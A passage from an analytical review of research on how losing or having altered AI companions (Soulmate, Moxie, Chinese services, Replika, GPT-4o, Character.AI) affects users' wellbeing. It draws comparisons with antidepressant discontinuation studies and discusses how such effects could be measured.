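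Researchers disagree about how these symptoms affect mood. Kalfas, Tsapekos and colleagues (2025) published another meta-analysis, *Incidence and nature of antidepressant discontinuation symptoms*. According to Psychiatric News' *Antidepressant Discontinuation Symptoms Generally Nonserious* (2025), people who stopped an antidepressant had on average one more symptom than those who stopped a placebo or stayed on the drug, and worse mood was not linked to stopping. A doctor might therefore infer that a patient whose mood sinks after stopping is relapsing.

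*False reassurances based on inadequate data not helpful*, a reply by Moncrieff and colleagues to Baethge and colleagues, notes that 10 of the 11 studies in the main analysis covered people who had taken antidepressants for three months or less. The result may not hold for someone who has taken them for ten years. In response to this line of criticism, Baethge and colleagues say that none of three recent meta-analyses found a clear link between length of treatment and symptoms, and they call the evidence inconclusive. The same question applies to AI companions, because it is much easier to give people a chatbot for a month and take it away than to study people who have had one for years. A mild reaction after a month of use would not show that long-term users would also react mildly.

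Reactions also don't always fade quickly. *Post-acute withdrawal syndrome (PAWS) after stopping antidepressants* (Rennwald and Hengartner, 2025) found only seven studies of symptoms that lasted six weeks or more. In one small study, 15% of patients had such symptoms. This is too little evidence for a reliable estimate, but enough to make a fixed rule such as "anything after six weeks is relapse" unsafe.

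### Does tapering soften the reaction?

Doctors usually advise patients to reduce the dose gradually. *Slow Tapering of Medication and Psychological Support Limits Depression Relapse*, in Psychiatric News, reports on a recent review of 76 trials with more than 17,000 patients. The review estimated that tapering over more than four weeks with psychological support prevents about one relapse for every five patients, compared with stopping abruptly or tapering fast.

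Slow tapering without the support had no clear advantage over stopping abruptly. With the support, fast tapering had the same estimated effect as slow tapering, though the estimate for fast tapering was far less certain. The support may therefore matter more than the pace. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review and network meta-analysis of antidepressant deprescribing strategies*, psychiatrist Christiaan Vinkers called the review the most comprehensive to date but said the certainty of its evidence was mixed.

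The review mainly concerned relapse and had little data on discontinuation symptoms. Volkmann and colleagues measured these symptoms and found no fewer of them in patients who tapered for longer. This is weak evidence against tapering, because doctors set the pace and may have slowed it for patients who were struggling.

Tapering also makes it harder to tell when the reaction occurs. Some of Volkmann's patients took up to 18 weeks to come off their drug, and the researchers did not systematically record discontinuation symptoms during that time. A patient's worst symptoms may have passed before the first day without the drug. A trial that gradually reduced people's time with an AI companion would have to start measuring at the first reduction.

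### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Hollon's and Lewis's patients did not know whether their capsules contained a drug. Someone who loses a companion knows it is gone, and researchers cannot give her a placebo companion that seems the same but does nothing. An experiment can still show how much worse people feel after losing a companion than after keeping it, but not how much of that difference comes from the lack of conversations and how much from knowing they have stopped.

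The signs doctors use to recognize a discontinuation reaction are also of little use here. *Effects of discontinuation of serotonergic antidepressants prior to psilocybin therapy versus escitalopram* lists three: the symptoms start quickly, some of them are bodily, and they clear up soon after the patient resumes the drug. Losing a companion has no known distinctive bodily symptom comparable to the shock-like sensations some patients report. A quick start doesn't distinguish grief from the loss of a nightly comfort, because both begin at once. Getting the companion back would probably cheer up a grieving user, a dependent user and a user who had only lost a maintained benefit.

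Unlike patients who stop taking sertraline, users who lose an AI companion may mourn it as someone they knew. Doctors try to minimize discontinuation symptoms as side effects, but grief for a companion is partly a measure of what it meant to the person. A user who felt nothing when it vanished may never have got much from it. Grief also need not fade along a smooth curve like the one in the invented example. It can return on an anniversary, or on the first bad evening with nobody to tell.

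Average scores over time are a better guide to the effects of withdrawing a companion than the share of people who relapse. Relapse means that an illness has come back, which doctors can define by a cut-off on a scale. Many companion users were never ill, and a lasting fall in score from 58 to 50 could matter to them without crossing a clinical cut-off.

### Grief, dependency and addiction-like use

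*Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, a viewpoint article in JMIR AI by Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026), proposes terms for what happens when people lose an AI that supported them. It defines grief as the emotional reaction to losing an AI agent after forming a meaningful attachment to it. Dependency is psychological reliance on the agent for support or daily coping. Addiction-like use resembles a behavioural addiction, with preoccupation, loss of control and distress when use falls.

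These definitions fit clear cases well. After a shutdown, a woman who cries over a character she had talked to for two years, but sleeps and works as usual, is grieving. A man who never cared much about the character is dependent in Kelly's sense if he doesn't know how to calm himself before a shift without it. A student's use looks like an addiction if the student had been trying to cut down for months and spends the night after the shutdown looking for a way back in.

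Most cases will be less clear, because distress occurs in more than one of these states. Someone who opens the app forty times on the first day after it shuts down may be craving it, hoping her companion will answer, or both.

A more serious difficulty is that dependency in Kelly's sense is not the same as being worse off than if one had never started. The man may always have dreaded his shifts, and the companion may have been the first thing that helped. Losing it then returns him to where he would have been without it, so his benefit was maintained. Or he may once have calmed himself by phoning his brother, and stopped because the chatbot was easier. If he can no longer bring himself to call, the companion has left him worse off. In either case, he would agree that he relied on it every day, and he would get the same score on a questionnaire about reliance.

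Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that symptoms can return for several reasons, including relapse, loss of support and a treatment whose effects did not last. They know of no scale designed to measure the effects of ending a mental health intervention, and they suggest borrowing others, such as the Impact of Event Scale, which measures distress after a stressful event. These scales would first need to be tested on people who have lost an AI companion. The researchers' framework as a whole is also untested.

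In the article, Kelly and colleagues cite a trial that does not support their claim about withdrawal. They write that some users of Woebot, a chatbot that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy, had a resurgence of depressive symptoms after it was abruptly discontinued. The trial, *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017), randomly assigned 70 students to Woebot or an electronic book about depression. After about two weeks, the Woebot group was less depressed than the book group by 0.44 SD. The researchers took no measurements after that and list the lack of follow-up among the study's weaknesses, so the trial cannot show what happened to anyone who stopped using Woebot.

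Other research groups together the states that Kelly and colleagues try to separate. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, used language models to sort posts from two Reddit forums, one about chatbot addiction and the other about the dangers of AI. Their largest theme, with 176 posts, was "Addiction, Dependency and Relational Displacement", and one of their example phrases for it is "it felt comforting". But a person could feel comforted by a chatbot in any of these three states, or while getting a lasting benefit from it. People who post in a forum about chatbot addiction have also usually already decided that they have a problem.

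### Choosing what to measure

No single outcome can separate these possibilities, but several together can narrow them down.

| Outcome | What a change after the loss can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Whether people feel short of company | Whether they miss people or miss the companion |
| Mood | How strong the reaction is and how fast it fades | Whether the cause is grief, lost comfort or returning depression |
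| Human contact | Whether people resume contact that the companion had displaced | Whether they feel close to those they see |
| Daily functioning | Whether the loss disrupts sleep, work or study | Whether they have also lost a practical assistant |
| Grief | Whether people mourn this particular companion | Whether it had been good for them |
| Craving | How strongly they want to resume | Whether resuming would help them |
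| Self-reported emotional dependence | How much they feel they relied on it | Whether they would have coped better had they never started |
| Use of substitutes | How they fill the gap | Whether the need existed before the companion |

Researchers can compare former users with never-users on loneliness, mood, human contact and daily functioning, but not on grief, craving or emotional dependence, because people who never had a companion cannot report how much they miss it. Even a steep rise in these last three measures therefore cannot establish a negative legacy effect, though it can help explain one. If former users are lonelier than never-users after six months, no longer grieve and see fewer people than before, displacement of human contact is a better explanation than grief.

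Loneliness is the natural main outcome, since many people hope a companion will relieve it. However, the UCLA scale includes a question about how often people feel that they lack companionship. A woman who lost her AI companion on Tuesday may answer "often" on Friday simply because it is gone, even if she has plenty of friends. The number of people she met that week is less open to this problem. It can also rise as her mood falls, for instance if she visits her sister because she is miserable.

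Questionnaires also cover different lengths of time. The PHQ-9, the depression questionnaire used in both ANTLER and the Woebot trial, covers the previous two weeks. On day 3 after a shutdown, users still had the companion for 11 of those 14 days. If people averaged their feelings perfectly, the user with a lasting benefit in the invented example would report about 57 on a two-week questionnaire, although her score on the day was 49, so the acute reaction would almost disappear from the data. Short daily mood ratings would show it, and longer questionnaires make more sense from the second week on.

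Hollon and colleagues assessed patients weekly for two weeks, every other week until the end of the second month, and monthly after that. A similar schedule would suit a study of companion withdrawal, with frequent measurements while scores are changing fast and fewer later. The first measurement should come before users hear about the loss. Scores at three, six and twelve months could show whether people have settled. Two similar scores in a row are better evidence of that than any date fixed in advance. People who keep the companion and people who never had one need to answer on the same days.

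At each of those dates, researchers also have to ask what people are using instead. Suppose that former users without a companion settle at 44 points, while people who never had one average 50. Suppose also that 39% of former users, the same share as the ANTLER patients who went back to an antidepressant, have found a new companion by then and returned to 60. The average for all former users would be just over 50, and researchers would report a maintained benefit even though most of the group was dependent. Leaving out everyone who had found a replacement would not solve the problem, because those who stayed without one may be the people who needed it least.

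## Evidence from complete shutdowns

A closure takes the companion from every user at once, so researchers need not worry that people gave it up because they were already tiring of it. But it also leaves no users who still have the companion, so researchers have to estimate K, the average wellbeing of people who keep a companion, from users of another app. They also need outside data for N, the average wellbeing of similar people who never had one.

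The main studies of closures have neither group. They also collected online posts and answers to open questions, not wellbeing scores that could be tracked over time.

### Soulmate's last days

Soulmate was an app on which people created an AI companion, adjusted its personality and talked to it. It closed in September 2023. For her paper *Deletion, Departure, Death* (2024), Jaime Banks, who studies relationships between people and machines, put open-ended questions to 58 users in the days before and after the closure. The questions covered the loss, what users had decided to do about it and how they were coping.

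Most users described the loss as both emotional and technological, and they spoke of it as a death, some metaphorically and some literally. Many had prepared for the shutdown together with their companion. Most coped by saving the companion's persona to recreate it on another platform.

According to a Syracuse University article about the survey, a few people reacted with disappointment and others with deep distress, and many leaned on each other in online forums. Banks told the university that users had found "great fulfillment and gratification" in these relationships.

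Her survey is good evidence that some people grieve for an AI companion, but it cannot show whether Soulmate had helped them. A user with a lasting benefit and a user who had become dependent could both be miserable that week and call the closure a death.

Users' reports of fulfilment come closer to measuring K, but users gave them while losing the companion or just after. They may have remembered the relationship more fondly then than they would have rated it a month earlier. The 58 users were also a small part of a user base that the university puts in the thousands, and people who had tried Soulmate only briefly, out of boredom, had little reason to answer questions about its end.

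### Moxie and the children who used it

Moxie was a talking robot that the company Embodied sold to help children practise social and emotional skills, such as taking turns. It cost $799 and depended on data centers for its main functions, according to Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye*. In 2024 Embodied announced that it was shutting down and could no longer pay for the servers.

Parents posted videos of their children's reactions. Longreads (2026) describes one child wailing that she did not want the robot to leave. It also describes a parent who wrote that their autistic child was devastated and another who hoped the company would allow a couple of days for goodbyes.

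Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026), in *Rip Moxie*, analysed Embodied's public communications and users' online reactions. They concluded that the company had missed chances to prepare families for the robot's final conversations. Parents had to comfort the child, deal with the technical side and find an explanation. Some of the distress may therefore have come from how the company handled the closure. If so, losing two equally valuable companions could cause very different amounts of grief, depending on how much warning users had and whether they could say goodbye.

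Another study of the same closure, *I don't Want You to Die* (2025), asked 72 people in the United States who was responsible when a child suffered after losing Moxie. Their answers are relevant to what companies owe their customers but don't measure how the children were doing.

Embodied had marketed Moxie on the promise of a lasting benefit. Children who learned to take turns with the robot were supposed to keep doing so with other children. Researchers could have tested this by comparing the turn-taking of former Moxie owners six months after the closure with that of similar children whose parents had wanted the robot but never bought one. Neither study did this, and videos of crying children are no substitute for this comparison, because a child can be upset at losing the robot and still be better at sharing in class because of it. The videos also leave out children who weren't upset,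 since their parents had no distress to film.

### Why similar losses affect users differently

For *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong and colleagues looked for explanations in five Reddit communities devoted to chatbots and AI relationships. They started with 307,717 posts that still had text and used a language model to pick out 86,551 that seemed to discuss the end or disruption of a relationship with an AI companion. They then read about 800 of these in several rounds, until further posts added nothing new to their categories.

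The larger figure is an unreliable count of losses. When the researchers classified 500 random posts by hand, only 10% were about an ending, which would come to about 31,000 in the whole collection. Nearly 84% of the posts the model picked out came from the forum for Character.AI, which had not shut down. Much of the study therefore concerns altered companions, so its findings apply less certainly to complete shutdowns.

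The first factor associated with distress was how human the companion seemed to the user. People who gave it a name, called it "he" or "she" and described it as a partner or family member wrote about crying and heartbreak, while people who treated it as a tool wrote that the change was annoying and asked whether others had the same problem. But the researchers judged both human-likeness and distress from the wording of the same posts. A user with a dramatic style might call a chatbot her soulmate and a minor glitch a tragedy, so writing style may explain part of the link.

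Users who believed they could get the companion back tended to keep trying. One repeatedly loaded old conversations and letters into a chatbot, knowing that the companion would glitch and "die again", and wrote of being addicted to the cycle. Users who thought the companion was gone for good were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on.

If this holds, a complete shutdown could be easier to recover from than a change that keeps the companion's name but makes its personality unfamiliar. The posts are weak evidence for that because people post for different reasons. A user who still hopes for a repair asks the forum for help, while one who has accepted the loss may write a farewell or nothing at all. Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge that a post's purpose affected what they could observe in it.

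Control over the ending also seemed to matter. Users who blamed the company often imagined that the real companion was still there, trapped behind a safety filter, and tried to rescue it. Users who had chosen to end the relationship wrote with a greater sense of closure. Being in control may have made the ending easier, or they may have left because they were already ready to.

One user said that a companion had helped them realize they were transgender and given them the confidence to come out and begin transitioning. They left the companion, with some pain, to live more fully offline. The study contains no clearer description of a lasting benefit, but the user wrote it as a farewell, too early to show whether the benefit lasted.

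Even people who chose to leave could feel distress. A married father deleted a role-playing app because he was spending more and more time in its imaginary world. He thought the decision was right but felt empty and broken. His reaction could reflect dependence or ordinary grief after a sensible choice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues collected single posts and did not follow the people who wrote them, so it is not known how long his distress lasted.

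### China's withdrawals in 2026

Five Chinese state agencies published the Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI on 10 April 2026, and the rules have been in force since 15 July. They cover services that simulate a human personality and offer sustained emotional interaction. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the main provisions. Providers may not encourage emotional dependence that damages users' real relationships, and they may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. They must let users copy their chat histories, remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and give notice before ending a service, though the rules set no minimum notice period.

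Nothing in this summary bans virtual partners for adults, and companies responded in different ways.

| Service | What happened to companions | Conditions for users |
|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | Withdrawn on 30 June | Users had to copy or screenshot conversations beforehand |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | Withdrawn on 15 July | Users could view and save old conversations until 15 October |
| Qianwen, also called Qwen (Alibaba) | Withdrawn by 15 July | Access to old conversations ended with the service |
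| Maoxiang (ByteDance) | Continued | Blocks for minors and two-hour reminders |
| Xingye | Continued | Fewer characters for minors, and none between 22:00 and 06:00 |
| Zhumengdao | Continued | More protection for minors and a review of existing content |

The companies that withdrew companions said or implied that they were complying with the rules, while some users suspected commercial motives. Yuan and colleagues did not try to determine which was true.

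For a study of wellbeing, these withdrawals have an advantage over the end of Soulmate. Doubao and Qianwen are general assistants, and they removed only their "agents", the customized characters that many people used as companions. A Doubao user who lost her AI boyfriend could still ask the assistant for help with a spreadsheet, so if her mood fell, the loss of a practical tool would be an unlikely reason.

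The other advantage is that some companions remained available. Researchers could have compared Doubao users, who lost theirs, with Maoxiang or Xingye users, who kept them, in the same country and the same weeks. The comparison would have given an imperfect estimate of K. People choose these apps for different reasons, and Maoxiang is more oriented toward role-play. Its users may also have worried that their own characters would be removed next. Yuan and colleagues had a different purpose and did not measure wellbeing in either group.

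They collected posts from RedNote, a Chinese social media platform, between 10 April and 10 August. From 1,556 posts that a language model had marked as relevant, they drew a varied sample of 120. Of these, 31 had disappeared before they gathered the discussions, leaving 89 posts with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies.

Some users kept their old accounts in case the companion returned, while others moved it to a new service, deleted the app or stopped paying. One person wrote that they had said goodbye and now relied on themselves, but commenters under the same post urged people to keep campaigning. Others argued that taking AI away from people with no other emotional support would leave them with even less. The study cannot test this claim about a maintained benefit.

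The sample has the fewest posts from the period that would be most useful for studying recovery. Only 20 of the 89 posts date from after 16 July, and none could date from more than 26 days after the main shutdown. Of the later posts that the researchers had selected, 41% were gone when they returned to collect the comments, compared with 18% of the posts from before the shutdown. These missing posts could bias the results in either direction, because people might delete a post when they feel better and find it embarrassing, or when they feel worse and want to withdraw from the discussion.

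Yuan and colleagues also searched for phrases such as "AI lover", "agent revival" and "opposition to AI-agent removal". These terms suit a study of how people respond to losing a companion they valued, but searches for them are much less likely to turn up users who were glad to see it go.

### What individual users told reporters

*Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes Li Linlin, 24, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years. She was unable to say goodbye before losing him and cried for days afterward. She still missed him when the report appeared in August.

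Another user in the same report, Song Wenxin, relied on AI when she moved to Chengdu for her first job and knew nobody her own age. She said she was not too emotionally attached to it. As with the woman in the new city, AI may have helped her through a difficult period, after which she no longer needed it much, or she may never have been close to it. Either history could lead to the same mild reaction to losing a companion.

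Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) gives two more detailed accounts. A 24-year-old postgraduate, also surnamed Li, had sometimes talked for five hours a day or more with an agent based on the video game character Scaramouche. She said that the agent had pulled her out of a spiral of self-doubt and made her see that she was a worthy person, and the shutdown felt to her like a breakup.

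Li spoke to the reporters after the shutdown was announced, so she described what she had gained as well as what she was losing. If she still believes in her own worth a year from now, and would not have come to believe it without Scaramouche, she has a lasting benefit even though she grieved the loss.

The other account is of a woman surnamed Chen, who created an agent modelled on her former boyfriend in November 2025 and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She had wanted to say things she had bottled up, but the conversations became an addiction and made her cling harder to the past. Even so, she was overcome with grief when Doubao removed the agent. She joined a campaign group, moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for another copy of her former boyfriend on a third platform. She said she would gladly pay to have the original back.

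Chen's case shows why neither grief nor a wish to return is a good measure of benefit. She said the agent had kept her from moving on, yet she reacted much like users who said theirs had helped them. Her distress in the summer of 2026 does not show whether she will be better off without the agent in a year, or whether she would have been better off never creating it.

None of these users reports relief or improvement after a forced shutdown. This is weak evidence that such reactions are rare, because both news stories were about grief, as their headlines show, and a user who felt better would have had no obvious place in either. The clearest accounts of improvement come from the Reddit users who decided to leave, and people who make that decision may already be recovering.

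### Rebuilding the companion elsewhere

Most of Banks's respondents saved their companion's persona for use on another platform. Many Doubao users similarly copied character descriptions, conversations, pictures and voice recordings into other apps. Some asked their companion to summarize its personality and memories before it disappeared. Others connected their own interface to a commercial model or ran a model on their own computer.

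Results varied among users who moved their companions to another service. Yuan and colleagues paraphrase one user as saying that she could still talk naturally with the companion after the move and that it remembered details of their past. Another felt that she was losing her lover again because his manner had changed. Some systems stored the old conversations but did not use them, or referred to events that had never happened. ByteDance had directed Doubao users to Maoxiang, but Sixth Tone reports that the two services did not share servers, and users doubted that the transferred characters would be the same.

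Many people who lost a companion were therefore never without one for long, which makes a shutdown hard to interpret as a withdrawal from AI companionship in general. Suppose that losing a companion and not replacing it lowers wellbeing by 10 points. If 60% of users find a substitute that restores three quarters of the loss, their scores fall by only 2.5 points, and the average fall for everyone is

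0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 5.5

Researchers who ignored the substitutes would underestimate the access effect by almost half. They would overestimate it if the copy disappointed its users so much that they ended up 12 points lower. The average fall would then be 11.2 points, which is more than if nobody had tried to replace the companion.

Comparing people who moved with people who did not would not solve this problem, because the two groups probably differ in resources as well as attachment. Rebuilding a companion takes time, technical skill and often money. One RedNote commenter who was advised to rebuild one did not own a computer.

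A shutdown measures the effect of losing one particular companion while others remain available. A regulator deciding whether to close a single service might want that figure, but it would be much weaker evidence of whether former users could manage without any companion.

### The missing months

None of these studies reports how the same users were doing more than three months after a shutdown. Banks's survey covered a few days, and the RedNote data end less than four weeks after Doubao and Qianwen withdrew their companions. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had posts from a longer period but could not follow individual users. The published evidence therefore describes short-term reactions far better than recovery, and it is not enough to distinguish a lasting benefit from one that requires continued use, or either from dependence.

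Soulmate closed more than three years ago and Moxie's maker about two, so a lack of time cannot fully explain the gap in the evidence. Former users become harder to find once the service that connected them has gone, and those still in a companion forum years later are unlikely to be typical.

In China, a three-month follow-up became possible only in October 2026. Doubao had announced that users could view their old conversations until 15 October, three months after it withdrew the companions. A researcher who waited three months to avoid the acute reaction would have reached Doubao users just as they were losing their last record of the relationship, and some might have been grieving again. Former Qianwen users would be a useful comparison because their access to old conversations ended in July.

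### Character.AI and the threat of a shutdown

On 12 October 2026, Character.AI announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it had filed for bankruptcy to sell itself under court supervision. The service stayed open, but the company said it would wind the platform down if it received no suitable bid. It also reminded users how to export their data.

A buyer emerged seven weeks later. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid more than $32 million for the platform and intends to keep it running, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2 December 2026). Adult users are to keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. The accounts of users under 18, whom Character.AI had already barred from open-ended chat, will not transfer to the new owner. The sale still needs court approval, with a hearing set for 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI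 expects to complete it around the end of the month.

If the sale goes through, most adult users will have faced the threat of losing their companions without losing them. Researchers could compare their wellbeing during those weeks with that of people on a similar app whose future was secure, to estimate how much of the reaction to a shutdown begins before the app closes. That estimate would also help them correct "before" scores collected after other closures had been announced.

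The threat could also change who is left to study. Some users may have exported their conversations in October and settled on another app by December. Those who stayed would then be more likely to have never heard about the bankruptcy, or to care little whether Character.AI survived.

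## Evidence from removed features and replaced models

Most of the disruptions that Do and colleagues list left users with some form of companion. The app still opened and the character had the same name and face, but it no longer flirted, or it was less warm than before.

Users are easier to find after a partial withdrawal than after a shutdown, because many are still on the platform. Companies also sometimes restore what they removed, so researchers can study the same people with a feature, without it, and with it again, which they cannot do after a shutdown.

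The drawback is that living with a changed companion differs from having none. Suppose a man with a maintained benefit has a wellbeing score of 60 while his companion returns his affection, and would settle at 50 without the companion. After an update, the companion rejects his affection every evening and his score drops to 40. Researchers who mistook that 40 for L, the wellbeing of people who have lost a companion, would conclude that he had become dependent, even though he might recover by deleting the app.

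### Replika's February 2023 update

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, 2024). The authority cited reports that minors could access sexually inappropriate content, and gave the company 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. Replika tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a feature of the paid subscription, for users everywhere.

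Luka, Replika's parent company, gave no warning of the change. Companions that had reciprocated sexual advances now replied "let's change the subject". Users did not know why the change had happened or whether it would last, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Seven weeks later, on 24 March, Luka let people who had signed up before 1 February go back to the earlier version.

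The update changed more than one feature. Free users, who never had erotic role-play, also wrote that their Replika's personality was different, and *Me and My Bot* (2026) quotes a message to users acknowledging that it had changed.

De Freitas and colleagues have studied how Reddit users reacted to an update to Replika. The newest version of their research, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, adds ChatGPT's move to GPT-5 in August 2025. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that the team classified 54,861 posts from forums about the two products, covering the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forums. Among posts about losing an attachment, about 20% on the Replika forums and 15% on the ChatGPT forums also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed"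 or "can't cope". De Freitas cautions that these are markers in language, not clinical assessments, and that people who post on Reddit are probably heavier users than most.

The 2024 version covers only Replika but gives more detail, using 12,793 posts by 3,784 people from January and February 2023. After the update, the average daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points. It did not rise over the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so the season or a general dislike of updates probably doesn't explain the change. The newer version gives a rise of 25 points after the same update. Both rises are large, but the gap between them suggests that the result depends a good deal on how researchers select and classify posts.

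The forums also went from 93 posts a day to 374. Some of the new posts probably came from people who had been content and silent until then. If people came to the forum because they were upset, the share of negative posts would rise by more than the average user's mood fell.

Posts that mentioned mental health problems, with phrases such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. Over the same weeks, posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321. Someone who had paid $69.96 for a year's subscription could be angry at losing part of it without being attached to the companion. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that their software had labelled sad and found that 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to losing the companion entirely.

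The share of negative posts was higher than before the update on almost every day until the data ended in late February. Judging by the posts, the acute reaction had not passed after three and a half weeks. Both versions stop before role-play returned on 24 March, so neither can show whether users' mood then improved.

### Experiments with an imagined update

The posts alone cannot establish why the update hurt users. De Freitas and colleagues suspected identity discontinuity, their term for users' feeling that the original companion was gone and something else had replaced it.

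The researchers first measured how attached users were to Replika. In a survey of 101 users recruited on Reddit, participants felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, though less close than to a close family member. Another 120 users imagined that things they used or loved had ceased to exist. On a 100-point scale, they expected to mourn a pet at 75, Replika at 64 and a favourite brand at 47. They expected to be equally disappointed, at 75, to lose Replika or their favourite app, which suggests that they were not just using "mourn" as a stronger word for annoyance. But people who join Replika forums are probably fonder of it than most users, and the second group's ratings were predictions about an imagined loss.

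The researchers then ran an experiment with 320 users of various companion apps. Each participant imagined an update that either left their companion unchanged or made it cold and uninterested in spending time with them. Half of each group also read that they could go back to the original version. Participants rated their mourning, how much less they valued the app, and whether they had lost the companion they knew.

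| Imagined update | Mourning with no way back (out of 100) | Mourning with the option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turned cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

The option to go back reduced mourning for a cold companion by about 12 points, though mourning remained far higher than for an unchanged companion. But the option increased mourning among participants who had read that nothing was different. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that it made these participants suspect a hidden change.

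In the researchers' statistical model, the sense of having lost the original companion accounts for most of the extra mourning. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the effect of coldness itself, because the researchers assigned coldness at random but could not assign the sense of loss. Participants also answered all the questions on the same page, and someone who disliked the update may have agreed with every negative statement about it.

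Another experiment, with 302 users, tested improvements to the companion. Mourning averaged 14 when the companion stayed the same, 21 when it became better at understanding language, and 40 when it could talk to more than 8,000 other users at once and was in love with over 600 of them. Participants agreed that this last companion was technically more capable than the old one, so a company could release a more capable model and still cause grief.

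All these experiments measured a first reaction to an imagined event. They help explain the immediate reaction but don't show how people would feel six months after a real update.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI introduced GPT-5 as its most advanced model, but many ChatGPT users wanted its predecessor, GPT-4o, which they found warmer. Most of the dates below come from Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), and the last comes from OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026).

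| Date | What happened to GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI launched it |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 replaced it as the default, and most users lost access |
| Within days | OpenAI restored it as an option |
| Late September 2025 | OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announced its retirement |
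| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retired it |
| 3 April 2026 | Business and education customers lost it in customized chatbots |

No source gives an exact date for GPT-4o's return, but Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026) reports that OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying users had needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

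Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied the protest that began with the August removal. The study covers 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, written by 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and 13% reliance on it as a tool, with 6% expressing both. One user who had lost a companion called Rui wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." These percentages do not show how many GPT-4o users were attached to it, because they are shares of posts in a campaign to keep the model, and accounts averaged nearly four posts each.

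Lai also examined the loss of choice, since OpenAI had replaced the model without asking anyone. Of the posts that mentioned this loss, 28% demanded rights or fair treatment, compared with 15% of other posts. The share was 52% among the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced". The language of grief and attachment was not clearly more common in posts that mentioned the loss of choice. Outrage at the company and grief for a companion therefore seem to be partly separate reactions, and a count of negative posts combines them.

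Wu followed the same hashtag until the end of March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% referred to trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, and 28% said no other model was an adequate substitute. Of all the posts clear enough to classify, only 2% were mainly about alternatives. Soulmate's users, by contrast, had often tried to recreate their companions elsewhere. Lai argues that people who identified their companion with GPT-4o itself could not imagine moving it and so had no option but to protest.

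People posted most around GPT-4o's retirement in February, although OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day by then. The number of posts evidently depends on how organized a campaign is, and not only on how many people have lost something.

The two removals also affected different people. In August, nearly everyone lost GPT-4o, including many who barely noticed. The people who lost it in February had preferred it to newer models for six months. They also had two weeks' notice, and by then OpenAI had given the newer models settings for warmth and enthusiasm. A difference in distress between the two removals would therefore not prove that people's attachment to GPT-4o had grown or faded.

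### Character.AI's restriction of teenagers

When Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s on 25 November 2025, teenagers lost conversation, the part most like a relationship, but kept some access to the characters. IBTimes UK's *Character.AI Bans Teen Chats with Chatbots* reports that they could still make short films, comics and broadcasts with them.

According to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, an expert named Halpern asked California's health department to warn parents to watch their children's mental health in the weeks after the ban. No published study appears to have measured how the teenagers fared on outcomes such as loneliness, sleep, schoolwork or time with friends. The ban may have hurt some of them and freed others from dependence, but nobody has reliable figures on how many.

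The evidence on teenagers who lost access to a chatbot consists only of individual accounts. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about several chatbots that a language model judged likely to come from teenagers. One user wrote that an app had helped them manage their mental health, but they could no longer use it because they were a minor. Others accepted that companies should block sexual content but thought a total ban also took away comfort and creative play. Another user reported having a panic attack on waking to find the site unavailable. Namvarpour and colleagues could not confirm anyone's age, and a teenager who stopped chatting and felt better had little reason to post about it.

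Some accounts from before the ban are of that kind. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), some teenagers described drifting away from Character.AI as they made new friends, and others decided to quit after realizing how much it had harmed them. A few left because the company had tightened its filters, and one gave up when the software blocked even hugs. Such departures complicate studies of partial withdrawals, because if the most frustrated users leave after a restriction, a survey of those who remain will make the restriction look milder than it was.

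A study of the ban would also have to deal with teenagers who stayed. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes Character.AI's age checks as weak and says that young people can easily sign up with a false age. Suppose that losing access increases loneliness by 0.2 SD, but 40% of 17-year-olds keep chatting under a false birth date. The average 17-year-old would then be lonelier than the average 18-year-old by only

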